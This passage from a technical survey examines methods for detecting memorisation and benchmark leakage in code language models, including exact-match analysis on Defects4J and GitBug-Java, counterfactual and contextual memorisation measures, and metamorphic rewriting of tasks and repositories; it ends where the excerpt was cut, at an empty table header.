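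Kong, Xie and Liu first looked at exact matches with the developer's fix. On Defects4J, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87.42% of those from CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, were exact matches. They also tested the models on GitBug-Java, which the models were unlikely to have trained on.

### Is an exact match improbable for a bug fix?

For many bugs, an exact match is fairly likely. If a loop runs one step too far because its condition is `i <= n`, the natural fix is `i < n`. A competent model would write it without having seen the developer's version.

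The strength of an exact match as evidence of memorisation depends on how many tokens the model could not copy from the prompt, not on the length of the function. In a 200-token function with a one-token fix, the model copies 199 tokens from the prompt, which requires no memory of the original fix, so the match should count as a one-token match.

The match rate also rises when the denominator includes only correct patches. Repair research distinguishes plausible patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones, which are equivalent in behaviour to the developer's fix (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026, *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*). Counting only correct patches therefore excludes every plausible patch that solves the problem with different behaviour, and leaves those most likely to resemble the developer's.

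Models also tend to solve the easier bugs, which often have short and obvious fixes. The invented figures below describe a model that has memorised nothing.

| Type of bug | Bugs | Correct patches | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One natural fix | 50 | 30 | 27 |
| Many possible fixes | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 28 |

Exact matches make up 80% of the correct patches, about the same as GPT-3.5's rate, but cover only 28% of all bugs. Real bugs may not divide this way, but the example shows that a rate of 79% or 87% among correct patches is not enough to reject the null hypothesis. Separate rates for short, obvious fixes and for long fixes that could be written many ways would be more informative.

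In a later version of *BloomAPR* (2025), Ma, Shin and colleagues tested two repair systems, each with six models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 mini. They used 217 Defects4J bugs, each confined to a single function, and removed comments and whitespace before looking for exact matches. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not among the tested models, write new bugs that resembled the originals but appeared in different, self-contained code. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the 12 combinations of system and model, as a share of all bugs.

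| Bugs | Passed the tests | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 53.9% to 83.0% | 6.5% to 23.0% |
| Newly written | 72.4% to 94.5% | 17.5% to 33.6% |

At these rates, at most 43% of the Defects4J bugs for which any combination passed the tests had an exact match. Yet the models had probably seen the benchmark. One of them, StarCoder2, was trained on Defects4J projects, and the three newest models could reconstruct whole functions from fragments. Exposure evidently doesn't always make a model repeat the developer's fix, especially in repair systems that keep revising a patch until it passes.

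The 43% and the 79% are not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues counted every bug with a patch that passed the tests, while Kong, Xie and Liu divided by correct patches only. The two studies also used different prompts, and Ma and colleagues left out the bugs from the benchmark's first release, which had been public the longest.

Exact-match rates were generally higher for the newly written bugs than for Defects4J, even though the models are very unlikely to have memorised the fixes for the new bugs. The code was simpler, and a language model had written the reference fixes, which probably made them easier for other models to guess. A model can therefore match up to a third of the reference fixes in a test set with little or no memorisation.

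### How good a comparison is GitBug-Java?

If GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama matched a much smaller share of the fixes in GitBug-Java than in Defects4J, that would be better evidence of memorisation than the Defects4J rate alone. But the benchmarks differ in more than how likely the models are to have seen them in training. Most of the code in Defects4J is for Java versions 1.6 to 1.8, and its projects are older and better known. Models may predict such code more easily because they have trained on so much similar code, even if they never saw these particular files.

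Some of GitBug-Java's projects also appear in training data. Ramos and colleagues found 61.1% of its repositories in the first version of The Stack and 38.9% in version 2.1, compared with 80% of the Defects4J repositories in both. A repository may be included without the fix, because the developer may have made the fix after the data was collected. Even then, a model trained on the project's code may have an advantage with its names and style.

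The problem is greater for newer models. De Koning and colleagues treat the GitBug-Java bugs as later than the cut-off dates of the models they tested, but Ramos and colleagues give 2024 as the cut-off year for three of the same model families (Llama 3.1, StarCoder2 and Gemma 2). The GitBug-Java bugs were fixed in 2023, so they could easily be in those models' training data.

The benchmark is also small. De Koning and colleagues excluded 44 of the 199 bugs because their fixes were not confined to a single function, leaving 155. With 155 controls, a conformal test cannot give a p-value below about 0.6%. A comparison of correct patches would have even less data. If a model fixed 30 of the bugs and matched the developer's version in half of them, the margin of error on the match rate would be about 18 percentage points.

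Ramos and colleagues' five-token test is another way to check for exposure. The table shows how often four models correctly predicted five tokens in the fixed files from each benchmark and in the new Java repositories.

| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 51% | 47% | 47% |
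| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 45% | 41% |

CodeGen-Multi does much better on Defects4J than on the other two sets, which is good evidence of memorisation. CodeLlama scores only six points higher on Defects4J than on GitBug-Java, although 87.42% of its correct Defects4J patches were exact matches in the study by Kong, Xie and Liu. The small gap doesn't rule out memorised fixes, because a few changed lines barely affect an average over entire files, but it makes it harder to attribute most of those exact matches to memorisation. A model could also score highly after seeing only the buggy files, since they are nearly identical to the fixed ones.

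One completion by CodeGen-Multi is stronger evidence of memorisation than any of these averages. Ramos and colleagues gave it the beginning of a text-replacement function from Lang, a Defects4J project, and it continued with 12 lines identical to the original. Some of them are predictable, such as a check that skips missing values. But the lines also multiply a number by 3, with the comment "assume 3 matches", and another comment mentions an upper limit of 20%. The task doesn't require those numbers or that wording, so a model that hadn't seen the code would be very unlikely to produce them all. The model may have learned the code from a copy of the library and never seen the benchmark, but either way it had memorised the passage.

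### When the original fix no longer fits

In their second event, Kong, Xie and Liu avoided the main problem with ordinary exact matches by changing the buggy code so much that a model should no longer produce the original fix, then asking for a repair again. GPT-3.5 still gave exactly the original fix for 81.82% of the bugs, and CodeLlama-7b did so for 88.24%.

In the ordinary test, skill and memory both make an exact match more likely. Here skill should make a match less likely, because a skilled model should adapt its code to the change, so a match is much better evidence of memorisation. Rewrites that preserve the code's behaviour, such as those of De Koning and colleagues, don't have this effect because they leave the bug and its correct fix the same.

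A model could still give the original fix for reasons other than memorisation. A weak model may overlook the change and apply a standard fix, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, because it has seen thousands of similar bugs. The original fix might also still be reasonable for some of the changed programs. Making the same kind of changes to unseen bugs would show how often this happens. If a model gave the original fix for 5% of them, a rate of 82% on Defects4J would be very strong evidence of memorisation. If it did so for 70%, most of the 82% would have another cause.

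### Why other detectors did poorly

Kong, Xie and Liu also evaluated existing memorisation detectors using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen memorised example than to a randomly chosen non-memorised one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Most of the results were below 0.5.

A result below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank examples the wrong way round. This can happen when the two groups differ in something besides memorisation, such as age or difficulty. It can also reflect errors in the labels, since no definitive record exists of what a model has memorised. Kong, Xie and Liu's own explanation is that the events these detectors rely on may not be improbable under the null hypothesis.

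Some memorisation detectors measure how predictable a text is to a model, often using the average negative log-likelihood. This is the mean of −log(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. A low value means that the text is predictable, which could be because the model memorised it or because it is ordinary code.

For CodeLlama 7B, Ramos and colleagues report averages of 0.44 on Defects4J, 0.48 on GitBug-Java and 0.77 on the new Java repositories. The two benchmarks differ by only 0.04, even though Defects4J is much more likely to be in the training data. GitBug-Java and the new repositories differ by 0.29, even though CodeLlama probably saw few of the files in either. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 would flag both benchmarks on average. A researcher who used only the new repositories as controls would conclude that CodeLlama had memorised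 GitBug-Java.

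## Matches that need no memory of the original

A model can complete a file exactly without having trained on it if the target is short, follows a common pattern or appears in the prompt. Researchers can filter out many such targets before a test. They can then estimate how many are left by giving the same prompts to a model that is as similar as possible but did not train on the code.

### Short targets and standard text

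*Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt ending in `range(10`, which any competent model will complete with the obvious closing bracket. A minimum target length removes such items. Pappu and colleagues dropped targets of fewer than 10 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues required at least five tokens for the single lines in RepoEval. Neither limit is high enough to make a match strong evidence of memorisation by itself.

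Long targets can be predictable too. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, list strings that earlier research had classed as memorised by Pythia, a family of open models. They include a parameter list containing `int t30, int t31, int t32` and a table of hexadecimal numbers containing `0xe0, 0xe1, 0xe2`. A model can continue either correctly just by counting.

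The list also includes the standard header of the Mozilla Public License. A model can't work out the exact wording of a licence, so it must have memorised the text, but not necessarily from the file in the test.

Removing comments before comparing code gets rid of most licence headers, but not import lists or common idioms. Requiring longer matches does little to exclude long boilerplate. Yang and colleagues rejected approximate matching for their study of CodeParrot because it would flag idioms as memorised. Even with exact matching and a six-line minimum, 277 of the 381 snippets they examined contained documentation, such as licence text or descriptions of functions.

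Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, measure how common a target is by dividing its probability after its own prefix by its average probability after 5,000 random passages from the training data. A low ratio means the model often produces the text whatever comes before it. For the largest models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met a standard test for memorisation had ratios too low to count as memorised.

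Those tests used general text collections. On code, the method can wrongly classify predictable text as memorised. For example, the continuation `int t33, int t34` is very likely after `int t32,` and extremely unlikely after a random passage, so its ratio would be huge. The same error would occur with a line that the model copied from the prompt.

### Interfaces and naming conventions

Suppose a Python class defines a method called `__enter__`, and the target is the first line of the next method:

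`def __exit__(self, exc_type, exc_value, traceback):`

A class needs both `__enter__` and `__exit__` to work in a `with` statement, and Python passes three arguments to `__exit__`. Programmers can choose the argument names, but many use these names. The line has 12 Python tokens, enough to pass a 10-token filter, and a model could easily write it without having seen the file.

A project's names restrict the choice in the same way. Dai and colleagues point out that a line added to an existing file has to refer to objects available there, so changing a name usually makes the line refer to something else or stops it working. They use this to defend their way of judging completions. This constraint also makes a match weaker evidence of memorisation, because a capable model will often produce the one name that fits.

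One of Yang and colleagues' examples has this problem. It is a function that CodeParrot reproduced from a repository with an Apache licence. The function reads a message field by field, using the line `(fname, ftype, fid) = iprot.readFieldBegin()`. Thrift, a tool that lets programs exchange data, generates functions like this from a description of the message, so nearly identical code appears in many repositories. CodeParrot may have learned the pattern from any of them.

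No simple text filter catches code like this, but benchmark designers can choose targets that are hard to guess. Ding and colleagues had annotators check 150 items from CrossCodeEval, who thought they could predict only 2% of the targets from the current file. In *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, five models did somewhat better, matching between 2.43% and 10.43% of the targets without seeing any other file. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate, even though it is much newer than the benchmark and so had more opportunity to train on the benchmark's repositories. Exposure to those repositories therefore does not explain the differences between these models well.

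### Copying from the prompt

Many code models are given the text on both sides of a gap, and that text sometimes contains the answer. In an example from Pappu and colleagues, the missing line is `leg.scrypt_hash(b'mysecretkey', b'mypassword', 1024, 8)`, and the model only has to copy it from a later line that prints the result of an identical call.

Copying matters most in repository benchmarks, because many completion systems search the project for code that resembles the unfinished file and add it to the prompt. Projects contain a lot of repeated code, especially in their tests. An example prompt for RepoCoder, the completion system for which Zhang and colleagues built RepoEval, contains an existing test with the line `pipe = self.pipeline_class(**components)`. The model has to complete another test that uses the same line. Even if the search excludes the target, it can return a near copy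 from another file.

Retrieved code can raise exact-match rates. GPT-3.5 matched 40.56% of RepoEval's single-line targets when it saw only the current file and 55.31% when the prompt also contained retrieved code. The repositories were newer than the model's training data, so this gain of almost 15 percentage points came from using the retrieved code.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested whether models follow retrieved code. They found 17 functions, from five popular Python projects, whose parameters had changed between versions, then asked two models to write code that called them. Each prompt contained the current definition, the outdated one, both or neither.

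When the prompt contained only the outdated definition, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an outdated call in 15 of the 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 13. Neither model wrote any outdated calls when given only the current definition or no definition, but with no definition only one of the 17 completions was correct. The models had probably trained on some version of these projects, yet the prompt almost entirely determined which version they used. The sample is small, however, and the models were instructed to use the retrieved code.

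A simple check is to run each item again without the retrieved files. If the match disappears, the model probably copied or adapted something in those files. But retrieved code can also help a model recall a memorised passage, just as a longer prefix can, so a lost match doesn't prove that memory played no part.

Pappu and colleagues instead removed items whose prompts were too similar to their targets. They used the normalised edit distance, which is 1 minus the edit similarity used for RepoCoder. Their program slid a window of the target's length along the prompt, computed the distance at each position and kept the smallest. They dropped the item if this smallest distance was below 0.5. The `scrypt_hash` line has a distance of 0 because the prompt contains an exact copy of it.

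This filter removes lines that a model could copy whole or with small changes, but not lines that it could assemble from names in different parts of the prompt. It can also remove lines that the model did memorise, if they happen to resemble other lines in the same file.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Filters remove only the causes that researchers have thought of, whereas an unexposed model can reveal others. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a training example x by the difference that training on it makes:

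mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Under exact match, a model has counterfactually memorised a piece of code if it reproduces the code and a model that wasn't trained on it does not. The closing bracket after `range(10` doesn't qualify, because both models write it. An arbitrary list such as `[2, 3, 7, 12]` counts as memorised if only the model trained on its file can complete it.

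Retraining a model without each example in turn would take far too much compute, so the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections and gave every model a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could use the same models to score every document. They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly.

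An old news report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, one of the highest values. Articles about share options that followed a template scored only about 0.04, because the models could learn the template from hundreds of similar articles.

The low score for templates is appropriate for judging whether a model learned a passage from one particular document, but misleading about whether the model can reproduce the passage at all. A licence header would score close to 0 even if every model reproduced it perfectly, because removing one copy from the training data leaves all the others.

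### A worked case from code completion

Pappu and colleagues combined their filters with an unexposed model to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of the task. They then train a separate reward model to give higher scores to completions that people like. Finally, the code model writes its own completions for a set of prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise their scores. A penalty discourages large changes from the fine-tuned model.

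The main experiments used Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers had a larger model, Gemini Ultra, write 6,554 short Python programs for cryptographic tasks, so they could control which models trained on them. For about 3,500 of the programs, the target was a random line. The others opened a file, and in about half of them the researchers inserted an invented file path containing a person's name, to see whether models would reproduce private information.

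After filtering, the model generated 64 tokens for each prompt by greedy decoding. The scoring program compared this output with the first 64 tokens of the target and accepted a normalised edit distance of 0.1 or less. For a 50-character target, the output could therefore contain up to five wrong characters.

Models often wrote the correct line and then continued. In one example, the target is `public_key.set_public_key_id("EC Public Key")`, and the output contains exactly this line followed by four others. The distance between the full texts is 0.82. To avoid missing such cases, the program slid a window of the target's length along the output and took the smallest distance, which is 0 in this example. The window also makes the test more lenient, because each position is another chance to match.

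A match counted as memorisation only if the unexposed model's output was more than 0.1 from the target. The table compares different ways of training on the programs. IPO (identity preference optimisation) trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

| Training on the programs | Random lines memorised | Invented file paths memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
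| Through the reward model only | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The low rates in the second row make sense because the code model is trained only on scores for the completions it writes, not on the reward model's training examples. IPO trains the model directly on the examples. The comparison isn't exact because the IPO experiments used different models, but the gap for random lines is too large for the difference in models to be a likely explanation.

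When Pappu and colleagues split the reinforcement learning prompts into 50-token prefixes and 50-token targets, they found that the model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes over the data. The rate was higher for larger models but stayed below 1%.

Reinforcement learning removed some of what the model had memorised during fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, the model had memorised 319 random lines after fine-tuning, and 43% to 47% of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning on other data. The model reproduced the invented file paths in 54.8% of cases before reinforcement learning. Afterwards the rate was unchanged with the strongest penalty, but fell to 46.8% with a weaker one and 12.6% with the weakest. Pappu and colleagues conclude that most memorised examples stay memorised, but this is true only of the file paths with the two stronger penalties.

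The 17.6% for fine-tuning may overstate how many individual lines the model memorised. By the strict definition, the unexposed model should train on every program except the one under test, but Pappu and colleagues used a single comparison model that had trained on none of them. Several of the programs they print use the same library, `legitimate_crypto`, so a fine-tuned model could learn its functions from one program and use them correctly in another. The test would count that as memorising the second program. Holding back a random subset of the programs from fine-tuning would show how often this happens.

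### When is a model really unexposed?

Deleting a passage from the training data doesn't always remove its content. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on web text and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

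Near-duplicates were a major reason. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates of every remaining sequence they looked up. When they deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new model completed only about 1%, and a larger share of these were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Forks and copied helper functions are likely to cause the same problem with code. A model trained without a repository may still have seen most of its code elsewhere, so comparing it with a model trained on the repository would underestimate how much the second model can recall.

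### Substitutes for an unexposed model

Researchers who can't retrain the model have to look for a substitute.

**An earlier checkpoint** is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, before the model trained on the code in question. It has the same design as the final model and shares much of its training, as in the OLMo-3 comparison described earlier. But later training also improves the model's general skill. Suppose the checkpoint matches 10% of the targets and the final model matches 18%. If the match rate on code that neither has seen also rises, from 9% to 14%, better programming probably explains about five of the eight extra percentage points. Without the match rate on unseen code, all eight would look like memorisation.

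A model from another company or laboratory can also be used for comparison, but its training data may contain the same code. Ghosh and colleagues gave OLMo-1B 10,000 strings that earlier research had found Pythia-1B to have memorised. OLMo predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly for 52.39% of the strings, and did at least as well as Pythia on 38.52%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such strings are predictable from context. This is true of one of their examples, a list of consecutive numbers, but not of another, the long checksum that web pages use to verify a popular JavaScript file. The checksum's characters can't be guessed from context, so both models must have trained on copies of it. Agreement between two models therefore shows only that the text is predictable or widely copied.

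The remaining option is to test the same model on files written after its cut-off date, as controls. These can be harder than the older files, for instance if they use new libraries. Suppose a model would match 12% of unseen old code but only 6% of new code. If it also matches 12% of the suspect code, half of those matches will appear to come from memory, even though none do.

The error can also go the other way, because many new files contain old code that the model has already seen. Language models now write a growing share of new code, which may be easier for other models to predict than code written by people. Careful matching of the controls reduces these problems, but it can't show whether the two sets would be equally difficult for a model that had seen neither.

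### Contextual memorisation

Ghosh and colleagues argue that counterfactual memorisation still does not fully separate recall from learned regularities, and propose a stricter measure called contextual memorisation. Both measures use loss, the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when predictions are better. Contextual memorisation compares the model's loss on an example with the lowest loss that a model not trained on that example reaches at any point in its training.

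The table gives invented losses for one line of code.

| Pass over the training data | Trained with the line | Trained without the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The unexposed model gets better at predicting the line as it learns the language, then worse as it starts to memorise other examples. Counterfactual memorisation compares the two models after the same number of passes, so it begins after the first pass, when the exposed model's loss is 1.1 and the unexposed model's is 1.2. Contextual memorisation begins only after the second pass, when the exposed model's loss falls below 0.8, the unexposed model's lowest loss. After the third pass, the counterfactual score is (1.0 − 0.4)/1.0 = 0.6, and the contextual score is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5.

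The stricter measure avoids attributing a gap to memorisation when the gap is partly due to the unexposed model getting worse. This matters most when models train on the same data many times, as they often do in fine-tuning. If the unexposed model is still improving when training ends, its final loss is also its lowest, and the two measures give the same final score.

Measuring contextual memorisation requires the same compute-heavy retraining, as well as a record of the loss throughout training. In their experiments with artificial languages, Ghosh and colleagues avoided much of the retraining by using an unseen string of similar frequency in place of each training string. They also tested natural languages. It is unclear how well the shortcut would work for code, where two equally common lines can differ greatly in predictability.

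The measure is also narrower than a developer worried about copying might need. In the experiments, larger training sets made unseen strings easier to predict, which reduced contextual memorisation even as the models reproduced more of the repeated training strings. A better code model could therefore have a lower score while generating more exact copies of existing code.

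## Changing the task to see whether the original code returns

Researchers who have no unexposed model can instead change the test item so that the original code is no longer the natural or correct answer. They then check whether the model still writes that code or solves fewer tasks than before.

Suppose a benchmark hides the line `return self.count + 1`. A tester could rename `count` to `total` everywhere in the file. The program behaves as before, but the right answer is now `return self.total + 1`. A model that wrote `self.count` would be using a name that appears nowhere in the prompt, which would be strong evidence of recall if the name were more unusual. The tester could instead change the method's description to ask for the previous number, which makes `return self.count - 1` the right answer and the original line wrong.

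Renaming, reordering functions and rewriting a loop all preserve behaviour, so the original fix still works once it uses the new names. Changing what the code should do, as Kong, Xie and Liu did with buggy programs, requires a new solution and new tests, but it means the original fix is no longer correct.

Most studies count how many tasks the model solves before and after the change, rather than checking whether it outputs the original code. They treat a fall as a sign of memorisation. This is weaker evidence, because a change can also lower the score of a model that has memorised nothing.

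### Asking for something slightly different

The harmful memorisation index combines both signs. *Memorize or Generalize?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related score, and its revised version, *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, introduced the index. The revised version used GPT-5 to rewrite all 378 tasks in the Python benchmark MBPP+ and all 1,140 in BigCodeBench.

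One MBPP+ task asks for a function that converts a whole number to binary, so that 8 becomes `1000`. The rewritten task asks for the digits in reverse order, `0001`. The old solution fails the new task, which is hardly any harder. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original and failed the rewritten version. Annotators judged the two tasks similarly difficult in 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs. They judged the remaining rewritten tasks easier about as often as harder.

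The index is

HMI = S × max(0, 1 − A_new / A_old)

A_old and A_new are the shares of original and rewritten tasks that the model solves. S is the average similarity between the model's answers to the rewritten tasks and the original solutions, where similarity is the mean of edit similarity and syntax-tree similarity. The index is high only if the answers resemble the original solutions and accuracy falls. For Llama-3.1-8B, S was 0.192 and accuracy fell by 37.3%, so the index was 0.192 × 0.373, or 0.072. Fine-tuning on the original solutions raised the index to 0.182, while reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for passing the tests raised it to 0.080.

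The best evidence that this approach can detect memorisation comes from the first version of the paper. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 226 MBPP+ tasks, then gave them rewritten versions of the same tasks. The table shows results for both models before fine-tuning and when they began to overfit. The similarity scores compare only syntax trees.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Rewritten tasks solved | Similarity to old solution | Similarity to new solution |
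|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before | 61.5% | 44.2% | 0.157 | 0.230 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after | 82.3% | 42.9% | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0.133 | 0.169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after | 62.4% | 26.5% | 0.639 | 0.244 |

After fine-tuning, both models often answered a rewritten task with something like the original solution, even though the task no longer called for it. Qwen's accuracy on the rewritten tasks barely changed, so the gap between its accuracy on the original and rewritten tasks widened almost entirely because Qwen had learned the original answers. Llama's accuracy on the rewritten tasks fell sharply, which suggests that what it had memorised interfered with solving them.

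Before fine-tuning, both models' answers were closer to the new solutions than to the old ones. Qwen still solved far fewer rewritten tasks than original ones, so the share of tasks solved can fall sharply even when the answers show little sign of the old code.

The results for the index have the same weakness. This table shows how far accuracy fell, as a proportion of original accuracy, for Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues don't calculate the fall for a model that solves fewer than 10% of the original tasks, because small changes would look very large.

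| Model size | Fall on MBPP+ | Fall on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27.0% | not calculated |
| 1.5B | 21.1% | 58.1% |
| 3B | 10.2% | 47.3% |
| 7B | 8.5% | 48.3% |
| 14B | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| 32B | 0% | 38.7% |

Larger models usually memorise more, but their accuracy mostly falls less here. On MBPP+, the index is 0.072 for the smallest model and 0.011 for the 14B model. Dividing each model's index by its fall in accuracy gives an S of about 0.27 for both, so the small model's answers were no more similar to the original solutions. Nearly all of the difference in the index comes from the fall in accuracy, which depends heavily on skill. A large model could have memorised every original solution and still have an index of 0 if it adapted them correctly.

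S can also be high for a correct answer. In one BigCodeBench pair, the task changes from finding the k largest numbers in a list to finding the k smallest. The correct solution only replaces `heapq.nlargest` with `heapq.nsmallest`, so it is almost identical to the old one. The earlier score partly avoided this problem by subtracting the similarity to the new solution.

Individual wrong answers can be more informative than an average over them. One original task asks for the area of a rectangle from its two sides, and the rewritten task gives the perimeter and one side. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but did not halve the result. Chen and colleagues count this as memorisation, but it looks more like an ordinary mistake in a new calculation. Two versions of the model, fine-tuned partly or wholly on rewritten tasks, multiplied the perimeter by the side. This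 applies the old formula to the wrong inputs, so it is much better evidence that the original code had returned.

To check whether new wording caused the falls in accuracy, Chen and colleagues had the tasks reworded without changing what the code had to do. Accuracy did not fall on MBPP+, and it fell by an average of 5.4% on BigCodeBench, compared with 45.9% for the rewritten tasks, so wording explains little of the falls. They accept that a general difficulty in adapting to changed requirements could still explain them, and that the index does not show whether a task was in the training data.

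### Rewriting buggy code without changing its behaviour

Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should not affect the result, then checks whether the result changes. De Koning and colleagues applied it to bugs in Java functions. Their software renames functions, parameters and variables using synonyms, turns `for` loops into `while` loops, swaps the branches of an `if` statement after negating its condition, and makes several smaller changes, such as replacing `i++` with `i += 1`. They used only changes that people had rated as natural in an earlier study, because strange-looking code might lower a model's performance for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

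Seven models tried to fix each bug ten times in its original form and ten times after the rewrite. The prompt contained the buggy function, its documentation, a failing test and the resulting error. An attempt succeeded if at least one patch passed all the tests. The closed models could generate five patches per attempt, while the open ones generated one. The table covers the Defects4J bugs that each model fixed at least once in the original form.

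| Model | Bugs | Original code | Rewritten code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |

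The paper's abstract gives 4.1 for GPT-4o. All seven drops are statistically significant, and results for some individual bugs changed completely. For example, Claude fixed a bug in the Jsoup library in all ten attempts at the original code and in none after the rewrite.

Part of each fall comes from how De Koning and colleagues selected the bugs. They required at least one success on the original code, which favours bugs where chance raised the model's success rate. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt. In ten attempts it fixes about 40% of the bugs at least once, with an average success rate of 12.5% on those bugs. In ten more attempts at the same code, the rate would return to 5%. This fall of 7.5 points is almost as large as StarCoder2's. With ten attempts the effect can't exceed 10 points, and it is much smaller for models that fix most of their bugs reliably,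 so it doesn't explain Llama's result. A second set of attempts at the original code would have measured the effect.

The results for GitBug-Java, the newer benchmark, are the main reason to suspect memorisation. Claude's success rate rose by 0.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.8, while GPT-4o mini's fell by 8.7. None of these changes is significant, but the comparison uses only 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini. The models' cut-off dates, in October or November 2023, are also late enough for some of the fixes to be in their training data.

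De Koning and colleagues also tested whether rewriting code reduced performance more when the original was familiar to the model. For four open models, they compared each drop in performance with the average negative log-likelihood of the original file, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. Among the more predictable half of the files, lower values were associated with larger drops, with rank correlations of 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.40 for StarCoder2.

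The abstract overstates this by calling it a strong correlation. StarCoder2's result is not significant, and only Gemma's would remain significant after correcting for four tests. In three of the models, the falls also grew again among the least predictable files, where memory is an unlikely cause. A model that often fixes bugs in ordinary, predictable code also has more room to fall there.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about Defects4J. They replaced more and more variable names with random ones, in five steps. The largest drop in score between consecutive steps was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. They concluded that models may be generalising on Defects4J, contrary to the usual concern about leakage.

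Another benchmark, ConDefects, produced the largest drops for most models, although its creators designed it to address leakage. If larger drops meant more memorisation, models would have memorised ConDefects more thoroughly than a benchmark that had been public about nine years longer. Djiré and colleagues point out that a drop can also come from gaps in a model's knowledge. They add that a model may still recognise a passage after renaming if it has seen many copies of it. A small drop could therefore mean that the model has memorised nothing, or that it has memorised the code very well.

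Their results for code generation, where they paraphrased the task instead of renaming variables, are also mixed. StarCoder2 had a drop of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data. CodeContests was also in the training data, but StarCoder2's result there did not stand out in the same way.

### Disguising a whole repository

Coding agents usually have to find the faulty code before they can fix it, so familiarity with a project can help them even if they don't remember the fix. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from popular Python projects. OpenAI had already argued that leakage made the benchmark unreliable for the strongest models.

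They began with a recall experiment. Experts divided each issue description into pieces, from general to specific, and showed them to a model one round at a time. The model also saw the issue's identifier, such as `django__django-11999`, but not the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not yet revealed. They sorted what they found into three levels:

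- names of the affected files or functions
- the logic of the repair
- lines of the patch or details of the tests.

For every model, more than 65% of the issues produced what Chen and colleagues call clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% produced evidence at the level of the patch or tests. The second figure is more convincing, because a developer who knows Django could often name the right file from half a description without having read the issue. Even a patch can be guessed if the fix is short and the description gives enough away. The experts did not repeat the procedure on issues newer than the models, so it is unclear how often they would have found such evidence by chance.

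The main experiment uses software called SchrodingerRepo, which disguises the repository at four levels:

1. A language model rewrites the issue description, and another checks that all the requirements remain.
2. The software gives the project's files, classes and functions new names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent sees and types the new names, while a translator runs its commands on the real code.
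3. Functions and methods appear in a different order in the files that the gold patch changes.
4. A language model rewrites the code near the fix in a different form that behaves the same way.

Chen and colleagues made three disguised versions of each issue and averaged the results. At the third and fourth levels, they kept a version only if the tests that passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. The table shows pass@1 for each level alone and for all four together.

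| Model | Original | Description | Names | Order | Local code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
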